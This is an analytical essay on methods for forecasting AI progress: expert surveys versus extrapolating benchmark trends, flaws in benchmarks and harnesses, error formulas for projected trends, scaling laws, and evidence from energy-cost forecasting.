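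To get from subfields to general AI, AI Impacts also assumed that general AI would arrive when the median subfield reaches human level, which it acknowledged is an imperfect proxy. A few subfields might be enough, or general AI might depend on subfields that don't exist yet. If general AI required human-level performance in every subfield on Hanson's list, Husfeldt's answer would put it almost 4,000 years away. The projection also depends on which subfields are included. The 2016 survey covered machine learning researchers and left out some areas on Hanson's list, including analogical reasoning and knowledge representation.

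AI Impacts also excluded answers of 100% or more from its 2016 calculation, because it was interested in the remaining progress. The exclusion affected at most four of the 111 responses, so it can't have moved the median far. But if the aim is to find when half of all subfields will have reached human level, those already at that level should count.

Finally, the method projects each subfield separately. One general technique could speed up translation, question answering and explanation together, and the people working on each wouldn't find it in their own field's history. The 2016 answers give some reason to doubt that respondents had a consistent picture of how the parts relate to the whole. Those who named machine learning or deep learning as their area implied a median of 32 years, and those who named a narrower one implied 44. Human-level performance across machine learning ought to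 take at least as long as in a typical part of it. (AI Impacts puts 69 people in the first group and 70 in the second, more than the 107 responses it used overall, so the comparison needs some caution.)

### What happened in language

Language is the best field for checking Hanson's approach, because two of his respondents gave estimates for it and a great deal has happened since. At a constant rate, Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% of the distance to human-level ability implies reaching it in 2093, and Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% implies 2196. By 2026, the field would have covered 33% of the distance at Cardie's rate and only 15% at Kautz's.

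Both look far too slow. AI systems were writing high-school essays by 2022, as Asterisk notes. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis 2026) describes results on SimpleBench, a benchmark of common-sense questions such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. Advanced high-school students score about 75%. OpenAI's o1 model scored about half that, and the first models have now roughly reached human level. One benchmark doesn't cover all of language, and nobody can calculate the true percentage because the distance has no agreed unit. Still, it is very hard to believe that a field that produced barely usable translations in the 1990s has come only 15%, or even 33%, of the way from there to human ability.

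The formula is partly to blame, because it assumes a constant rate of progress. Kautz told Hanson that progress in language had noticeably accelerated in the previous five years. We can't tell from his answer how much faster the field would get, but it was a good reason to distrust the projection of 2196. Cardie gave an estimate without commenting on acceleration.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that most AI experts didn't predict the rise of generative AI, and that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have. A defender of the method could point to this difficulty, but the 2016 respondents' direct forecasts for narrow tasks, several of which involved language, held up fairly well. On this evidence, asking researchers when AI would do a specific task worked better than projecting from how far they thought their field had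 come.

The slow estimates for robotics have held up better. Dollar's answer of under 1% for robotic grasping implied nearly two thousand years of further work, and in 2023 Asterisk still listed folding laundry among the tasks that AI hadn't mastered. That is consistent with slow progress, but nine years is too short to test such a long projection.

The failure in language counts against only part of the claim that projecting trends works better than asking experts about general AI. Cardie and Kautz recalled how fast their field had moved, and neither gave Hanson a series of measurements. A measured trend in a domain has a fixed scale, which avoids the problem of vague percentages, and any acceleration should be visible in the data. But someone who fits a straight line to twenty slow years can still be misled by assuming a constant rate. The failure also doesn't show that the direct surveys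 have the right date for general AI.

When AI Impacts interviewed Hanson in September 2019, he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. He accepted that AlphaGo was an unusually large advance, but thought it fitted the pattern of occasional jumps over the previous 70 years of computing. In March 2023, he wrote in *AI risk, again* about the alarm that ChatGPT and other large language models had caused.

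AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) again asked researchers how much of the distance their areas had covered. The results page doesn't report the answers, but it links to the anonymised dataset.

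## Choosing a measure of progress to project

Hanson's respondents had no fixed scale for placing their subfields. A benchmark provides one, but a forecaster can project its scores only if the task stays the same and the test conditions are comparable, so that scores mean the same thing from year to year. The forecaster also needs enough measurements before the forecast date and room for the score to rise. In 2025 and 2026, well-known AI benchmarks fell short on each of these conditions.

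### A stable task

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains research problems. When Epoch released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), by October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. An AI-assisted review then found errors in 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

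Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 39.6% on Tier 4 in April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It scored 78% on the corrected problems, according to a leaderboard cited in *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied. Different testers may have produced the two figures, so the 38-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the correction. But joining the old series to the new one would show a rise from 39.6% in April to 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, and most of that rise would come from repairs to the test.

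The errors also distorted an estimate of what AI systems couldn't do. In October 2025 Epoch found that models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, counting any problem that any model had solved even once. It guessed that further runs would raise this to 70% at most. Allowing for errors in 10% of problems, that left about 20% that the models couldn't solve. The later review found no errors in about 57% of Tiers 1–3, almost exactly the share that models had already solved. This may be partly a coincidence, since a model can sometimes get credit on a flawed problem, but much of the apparent limit on the models probably came from errors in the problems.

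Epoch had also projected that scores on Tiers 1–3 would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Fable 5 scored 87% that June, but on the corrected problems. Whether the projection came true depends on which version of the problems it referred to, and nobody had a reason to specify that in 2025.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had two faults that pushed its scores in opposite directions. A model has to fix a reported problem in real software, and its solution counts only if it passes tests that the model can't see. The best score rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned,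 so they rejected correct solutions that used another name.

OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the rate of flaws in the other 362 tasks is probably lower. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't seen the tasks in training would score at most around 84%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which means they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Flawed tasks lower scores and exposure in training raises them, so the flattening of the curve is weak evidence about whether progress in programming had slowed.

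OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some tests checked too little of the requested work, so incomplete solutions passed.

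### Comparable conditions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score reflects how efficiently an AI system completes them compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two best scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because they were achieved with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember.

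ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of those levels appear here.

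| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Turning on the two memory features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

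OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the 7.8% came from the standard harness, which was not the one used for Astra's score, so the like-for-like gain is 55 points instead of 92. A forecaster could use either harness, as long as every model in the series is tested with the same one. ARC Prize plans to publish results from both harnesses from now on, so forecasters should be able to keep a separate series for each.

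Other changes in test conditions are easier to miss. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit on how much text models could use on each FrontierMath problem tenfold, because more models were reaching it. It reran only some recent, high-performing models, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked those answers wrong. Similar trouble with GPT-5.2 Pro led Epoch to enter the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, where the model scored 31%, according to *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

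### Enough points before the forecast date

In July 2026, someone who wanted to project OpenAI's progress on ARC-AGI-3 had only two scores to use, 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Projecting the same gain in points gives 15.2% for the next model, while projecting the same growth factor gives 152%. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, far from both projections, and no one could have told from the first two scores which projection would be closer. A third score helps to choose between curves, but checking that choice requires at least one more.

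Testing more models doesn't necessarily make a trend easier to project. A dozen models released in the same month show how developers compare, but they add only one point to a series of best scores over time. Each point can also be very uncertain. The original version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro's score as 19%, plus or minus 6 points. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. With scores this noisy, a forecaster could easily mistake a lucky run for faster progress.

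### Room below the ceiling

FrontierMath's Tier 4 was meant to stay difficult. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3% (3 of 48 problems) and most leading models scored zero. About fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set (40 of 41 problems).

No later model can improve on 97.6% by more than one problem. A straight line from the first score to the last rises by 6.5 points a month and passes 100% in the month after Astra's release. Forecasters can transform the scores to stretch the scale near the top, but this doesn't add harder problems. The zeros at the start can also miss progress, because a model can improve a great deal before it solves its first problem.

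A low starting score therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will remain useful for projection. In July 2025 Tier 4 appeared to have more than 90 points left to gain, yet it would have been useless for a forecast of 2028. A quantity with no fixed maximum, such as a chess rating or a time horizon, is a safer choice for a projection over several years.

### Series chosen in hindsight

Even a series that meets all four conditions can make trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is if people picked the series because its trend held. Smooth curves make good charts, so people cite them for years, but they have little reason to keep citing a series that stalled or that its maker abandoned. Suppose forecasters project 20 series, of which 10 continue as expected and 10 don't. If later articles mention eight of the successes and one of the failures, the method appears to have worked 89%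 of the time when it worked half the time.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after its scores had almost levelled off. The audit gave it good reasons to stop, but a backtest built from the benchmarks in current use will now leave out a case where continuing the earlier rise would have given too high a forecast.

A measure can also be discontinued after people have forecast it. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked people whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high during the year. The median probability was 40%. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its risk framework, as Epoch AI notes in its analysis of the survey, so the forecasts could not be scored.

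Selection can also work against the method. Developers lose interest in tests that models have nearly completed, so the abandoned series include some where progress was faster than anyone projected. The bias is hard to estimate because the missing series are hard to find. The remedy is to list the series before the outcomes are known and report every one, as the AI Digest did with the five benchmarks in its survey.

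### Benchmarks that rise together

Five correct projections on five benchmarks are less evidence than five independent successes if the same improvement in the underlying models drives all five scores. Epoch found that results on the AI Digest's five benchmarks, which cover programming, machine learning research, cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics, were "quite correlated", perhaps because they all reflect one general capability. Results also overlap within FrontierMath. Of the 165 problems in Tiers 1–3 that any model had solved by October 2025, 140 had been solved in at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch compared. Epoch's 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had solved.

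If the errors of n forecasts are equally large on average and each pair has the same correlation ρ, the average of those errors is as uncertain as an average of this many independent ones:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With five benchmarks and an assumed correlation of 0.8, the result is about 1.2. Using twenty benchmarks barely changes it. The relevant correlation is between the forecast errors, since two scores can both rise every year and still miss their projections for unrelated reasons.

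The AI Digest survey suggests that forecasts for different benchmarks don't always err in the same direction. The median forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified. But the human forecasters may have made different mistakes on different questions, so the errors of a mechanical trend rule could be more closely related.

### Training towards the test

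A benchmark score is meant to measure a wider ability, but it does so less reliably when developers aim for the score itself. Epoch says that AI companies have people whose job is to raise SWE-bench scores, and that Anthropic often lists this benchmark first when it announces a model. Such effort can make the score easier to forecast, because a company that falls behind the trend will work to catch up. A forecaster may then predict the score correctly but misjudge how much the models have improved at programming.

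New tasks can show how far benchmark scores differ from models' actual ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have encountered those vulnerabilities in training, so it built another version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new tasks may simply be harder, so the drops don't reliably measure how much the models had learned in advance. Astra was well ahead of Sol on both versions, which suggests that the improvement was real even if the original scores exaggerated what either model could do.

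Access to a test doesn't always produce this effect. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld. Leaked answers would cause the opposite pattern, although the difference isn't statistically significant.

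### Composite indices and fresh tasks

Defenders of trend extrapolation can reply that better measures reduce these problems. A composite index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so one flawed test distorts it less. The index can also continue after a test reaches its ceiling if its makers add harder tests.

Combining benchmarks into an index helps more with ceilings than with correlation, since errors that the benchmarks share don't cancel out. The result also depends on what goes into the index. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra first on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. OpenAI had therefore advanced on one index but not on the other.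 Artificial Analysis soon replaced its index with a version that had harder tasks and more private tests, which may be an improvement but interrupts the series.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) deals with leaked answers more directly, by using problems that had no solutions for AI systems to memorise. It tested five systems on 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each the same budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% of them. A computer program checks each proof. Bloom selected the problems, and every system faces the same list, so the results include failures. Earlier reports of AI systems solving several open problems don't show how many attempts failed.

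The choice of problems still involves judgement, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls "highly subjective". A bigger drawback for forecasting is that a new test has no earlier scores, and nobody can fit a trend to a single score of 3%. Running older models on the new tasks can supply some of the missing scores. OpenAI did this when it tested Sol alongside Astra on the recent vulnerabilities. This method works only while the older models remain available. Once the tasks and solutions are public, later models may have trained on them.

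## Fitting a trend and stating its error

Once forecasters have a series of comparable scores, they choose a scale on which progress looks roughly steady, fit a line, extend it to the forecast date and estimate how far off the projection could be.

### Logarithms and logits

A logarithmic scale is the usual choice for a quantity that grows by multiplying, such as computing power or a time horizon. On this scale, equal growth factors become equal steps, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. With base-2 logarithms, the slope of the line is the number of doublings per year. The slope depends on which years are included, as in METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons.

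A percentage score needs a different scale because it can't pass 100%. The usual choice is the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, and so does going from 90% to 98.8%, so the two improvements are the same size on the logit scale. A straight line on this scale becomes an S-shaped logistic curve in percentages, which approaches 0% and 100% but never reaches them.

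OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table compares two ways of projecting the same improvement for two more generations of models, first in percentage points and then in odds.

| Model | Straight line | Odds of a correct answer | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (measured) | 70.0% | 2.3 | 70.0% |
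| GPT-4 (measured) | 86.4% | 6.4 | 86.4% |
| One generation later | 102.8% | 17.3 | 94.5% |
| Two generations later | 119.2% | 47.1 | 97.9% |

The straight line gives an impossible score after one generation. The logistic forecast of 94.5% is possible, but it is based on a maximum score of 100%. If faulty questions lowered that maximum to 90%, the same calculation would give 89.5%.

The scale matters again when a forecaster joins an old benchmark to its replacement. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the logit scale, gains on MMLU-Pro were 0.98 times as large as gains on MMLU. The ratio was 1.31 with percentages and 1.98 with logarithms of the scores. Six systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and Costa notes that the two tests demand different kinds of reasoning.

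Costa found a related problem with time horizons after METR replaced version 1.0 of its test with version 1.1. Among seven systems measured on both, each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Joining the two series without adjustment could therefore exaggerate progress, as with the corrected FrontierMath. He estimates that detecting a 10% difference of this kind would take about 31 systems.

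### Why the error grows with distance

The most useful formula for the error of a projected trend comes from research on the costs of technologies such as transistors and industrial chemicals. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a steady amount plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

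Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and nₜ is the shock. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift. That estimate depends only on the first and last values in the data, so the method is the trend rule applied to logarithms.

A forecast from an ordinary regression line assumes that a bad year is temporary and that the next value will return to the line. In a random walk, a bad year shifts every later value. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

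A forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the estimated drift was off to begin with. An error in the drift grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. Farmer and Lafond combine both sources of error in one formula:

expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of yearly changes in the data, and the result is in units of the estimated variance of a single year's shock. The accumulating shocks contribute τ, and the uncertain drift contributes τ²/m. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster having to estimate the size of the shocks from the same few data points. Taking the square root gives a typical error, measured in typical yearly shocks.

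| Yearly changes in the data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

When a forecast covers a longer period than the data, uncertainty about the drift contributes more error than the shocks do. The formula needs at least four yearly changes, which require five data points.

To attach a 95% interval, the forecaster adds and subtracts this amount:

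t × K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples, and is 2.78 for five yearly changes and 2.09 for twenty.

Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every year on average, with yearly shocks of about half a doubling. The central forecast is then a 32-fold increase over five years. The 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 670-fold if the data contain five yearly changes, and from about 5-fold to 200-fold if they contain twenty. Many AI benchmarks have a history closer to five years than twenty, so a five-year projection from one of them should come with a very wide interval.

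Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. Starting from each possible year, they fitted the drift to the five most recent changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. An interval calculated from the simple formula would therefore have been about 30% too narrow.

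They also found that using more years of data reduced the errors, up to the longest window they tested in detail, which covered 16 yearly changes. Longer series are better only if the rate of improvement is stable, because the formula has no term for a lasting change in that rate. The formula also assumes that shocks are as likely to be bad as good, which can be only roughly true of record scores, since a record never gets worse.

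### Projecting against time or computing power

Forecasters can plot AI scores against calendar time or against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A trend over time combines the effects of more spending, better chips and better methods, so it continues only if their combined effect does. A trend against compute isolates the effect of compute, but forecasters can get a date from it only if they also predict how quickly compute will grow.

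Projecting scores from compute adds a second source of error, because the forecaster must also predict how much compute developers will use. Suppose a model scores 70%, and each tenfold increase in compute triples its odds of a correct answer. A forecaster who expects a tenfold increase within two years will predict a score of 87.5%. If developers manage only a threefold increase, the new model will score about 80%, even though the fitted curve was correct. When compute grows at a constant rate, projecting from compute and projecting from time give the same forecast. Compute becomes the more useful variable when its growth rate changes and the forecaster can anticipate the change.

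Compute figures are also becoming hard to get. Costa's sample contains 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed, meaning that their developers don't publish the trained model. He found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the closed systems, including every one from 2026. Only seven systems in the sample had both a compute estimate and a 50% time horizon from METR. The sample isn't a complete list of AI systems, but a forecaster trying to relate time horizons to compute would have few data points.

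In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues backtested the two approaches on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the best models in the next one. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, or a single score summarising several benchmarks.

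| Method | Typical error using compute | Typical error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the summary score | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date gave the smallest errors, although the direct methods were almost equal. The backtest included few leading models, so the differences could be partly luck. Pimpale and colleagues then used release date to make dated forecasts for AI agents, partly because developers had stopped publishing compute figures for most leading models.

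Outside AI, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found little difference between the two approaches. Projecting a technology's cost against the total amount produced was only slightly more accurate than projecting it against time, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

AI developers know how much compute they plan to use for their next model, so they don't have to predict it. They can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the larger model. These curves, which researchers call scaling laws, usually predict the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

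*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) proposed that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.054. Under this law, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 12%. The law should fail far beyond the model sizes tested, where the paper's equations for compute and for the amount of training text contradict each other. Small changes in the exponents move that point a long way.

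OpenAI put such a prediction to the test with GPT-4, using this curve:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, C is the training compute and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and reports that the prediction was very close.

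OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It registered these predictions before training finished. After setting aside the 15 hardest problems, it divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were accurate or nearly accurate for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

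This prediction is better evidence than a backtest because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the result. But it covers only one model, and OpenAI controlled both the training method and the compute. It also didn't address when anyone would build such a model. OpenAI warned that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a task named Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders couldn't repeat the exercise because the company kept GPT-4's compute secret.

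Predictions of benchmark results may not extrapolate across as wide a range of compute as OpenAI's prediction of loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a backtest that used models trained with less compute to predict how often an older open model, Pythia-12B, would solve the problems in a benchmark. The forecasts were useful only when the data included models within a factor of about 100 of Pythia-12B's compute. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss extrapolated across a factor of at least 10,000 in compute.

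### Predicting benchmark scores across developers

Outsiders who can't train a series of models have to fit their curves to models that others have released. Owen did this with training compute in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) explains that this is difficult because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.

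Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with measures of general ability. They took the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks and found that three combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. They then used logistic curves to relate these combinations to performance on harder tasks, including some on which other researchers had reported sudden, unpredictable jumps in ability. In the main test, they fitted the curves to the 47 models with the least compute and used them to predict the results of the 30 with the most. The curves predicted the stronger models' results well, and much better than compute did.

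They also registered their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The predictions again held up well. A separate test on AI agents is weaker evidence, because it held back only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

A serious limitation of the method is that it cannot predict dates on its own. As Pimpale and colleagues point out, forecasters can apply it to a new family of models only after testing those models on several other benchmarks. A good result shows that scores on one set of tasks predict scores on another. Predicting what models will do in 2028 would still require projecting general ability over time.

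In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' loss to their task scores. Only 18 (39%) followed the simple, smooth curve needed to predict scores from loss. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or fell as models improved. Small changes in the set-up also changed the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose smoothly as loss fell in one study but went up and down in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

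The 39% figure probably underestimates how often forecasts succeed. It counts sudden improvement as irregular, although Ruan and colleagues showed that a logistic curve can describe some sudden improvements. An average over many tasks can also rise smoothly when most of the individual tasks don't. But the result is a good reason to distrust a projection for a single task unless someone has checked that the task follows a regular curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, also describes the record as mixed. It adds that loss tracks ability closely when all the models have the same training data, which is unlikely for models from competing developers.

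The largest recent test supports compute-based prediction within narrow limits. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of open models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a logistic curve of score against compute, set so that 98% of models should score below it. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, using four periods ending in March 2025.

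On four benchmarks, the share of newer models that scored below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models scored above the curve more often than expected, because developers kept getting better results from the same compute. A forecast based on the older curve would have underestimated progress in mathematics.

This was a fairly easy test, because each set of newer models covered only three months and Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only within the range of compute that the older models had covered. The logistic curves also did only modestly better than a simple baseline. Averaged over the six benchmarks, they missed the intended 98% by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6.

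### What a backtest leaves untested

People who design a backtest usually know the outcomes already, which can influence their choices. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the full period. A forecaster in the middle of that period couldn't have known which ones to drop. They also set the parameter for how strongly neighbouring shocks resemble each other to 0.63, because that value matched the forecast errors they were trying to explain. A weighted average of estimates from the individual technologies gave 0.25.

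Ruan and colleagues made similar choices. They used three combinations of benchmark scores partly because three gave the best results in most of their experiments. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit on compute after seeing that many of the weaker models were close to perfect. The design therefore depended on the results, although this change made the test harder and so doesn't suggest that they were trying to flatter the method. They checked that other choices gave similar answers, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

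Comparing many methods creates the same problem even when each one is tested honestly. If six worthless methods each have an independent 50% chance of beating a baseline, the chance that at least one does is 98%. Pimpale and colleagues tried six methods, so the best one's 8.2-point error probably understates its error on new models.

Registering a forecast before the outcome is known avoids these problems. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's programming results, and Ruan and colleagues did it for models from summer 2024. Both sets of predictions mostly came true. However, OpenAI already knew how much compute it would use, and Ruan and colleagues had the new models' scores on other benchmarks, information that a forecaster projecting several years ahead does not have.

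## The longer record: energy technologies, chess and Go

Both methods have a longer record outside current AI benchmarks. Forecasters have used both to predict the costs of the same energy technologies, and the strength of chess and Go programs was measured long before they beat the best human players.

### Forecasting the same costs both ways

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a fair test. It compared forecasts from various past years, at most ten years ahead, with the costs observed in 2019. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that splits water to make hydrogen.

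The expert forecasts came from expert elicitations, which are structured surveys. The other forecasts came from four statistical methods, each built on one of two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, has costs falling by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law relates cost to experience:

cost = a × x⁻ᵇ

Here x is the total amount produced so far, and a and b are constants fitted to past data. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so if b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

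Each forecast gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome about nine times in ten. The statistical methods' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. A forecaster can achieve that just by giving very wide ranges. But the statistical medians were also closer to the observed cost than the experts' medians were for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

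Overconfidence probably contributed to the experts' errors. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the statistical ones. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in earlier reviews, where actual values too often fell outside the experts' ranges.

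Expert opinion and trend extrapolation both underestimated progress for five of the six technologies, with median forecasts higher than the real costs. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was change across the energy sector, driven by policy and social and market forces. Extrapolating past rates of improvement can't capture such a change, and averaging the result with expert opinion wouldn't have helped much when both were too pessimistic.

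The statistical forecasts were backtests, though. The experts answered between 2007 and 2016, without knowing the outcome, whereas Meng and colleagues chose their methods after solar power had become cheap.

The sample is also small. The project's database covers 32 energy technologies, but only six had both the expert forecasts and the observed costs needed for the test. Those six are related, since the same climate policies affected several of them, and all the outcomes come from one year. CMCC reports that the researchers warn against concluding that statistical methods do better in all or most cases. Experts can also forecast the cost of a technology too new to have a cost history, and neither rule works without one.

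### Simple trends and complicated models

Not every model has done as well as these simple rules. A report from the University of Oxford (2021) criticises the large energy models that governments use to plan for climate change, which simulate many technologies, regions and markets at once. By 2020, the average cost of solar electricity had fallen to roughly $50 per megawatt-hour, a scenario that, as far as the report's authors know, none of these models had ever considered.

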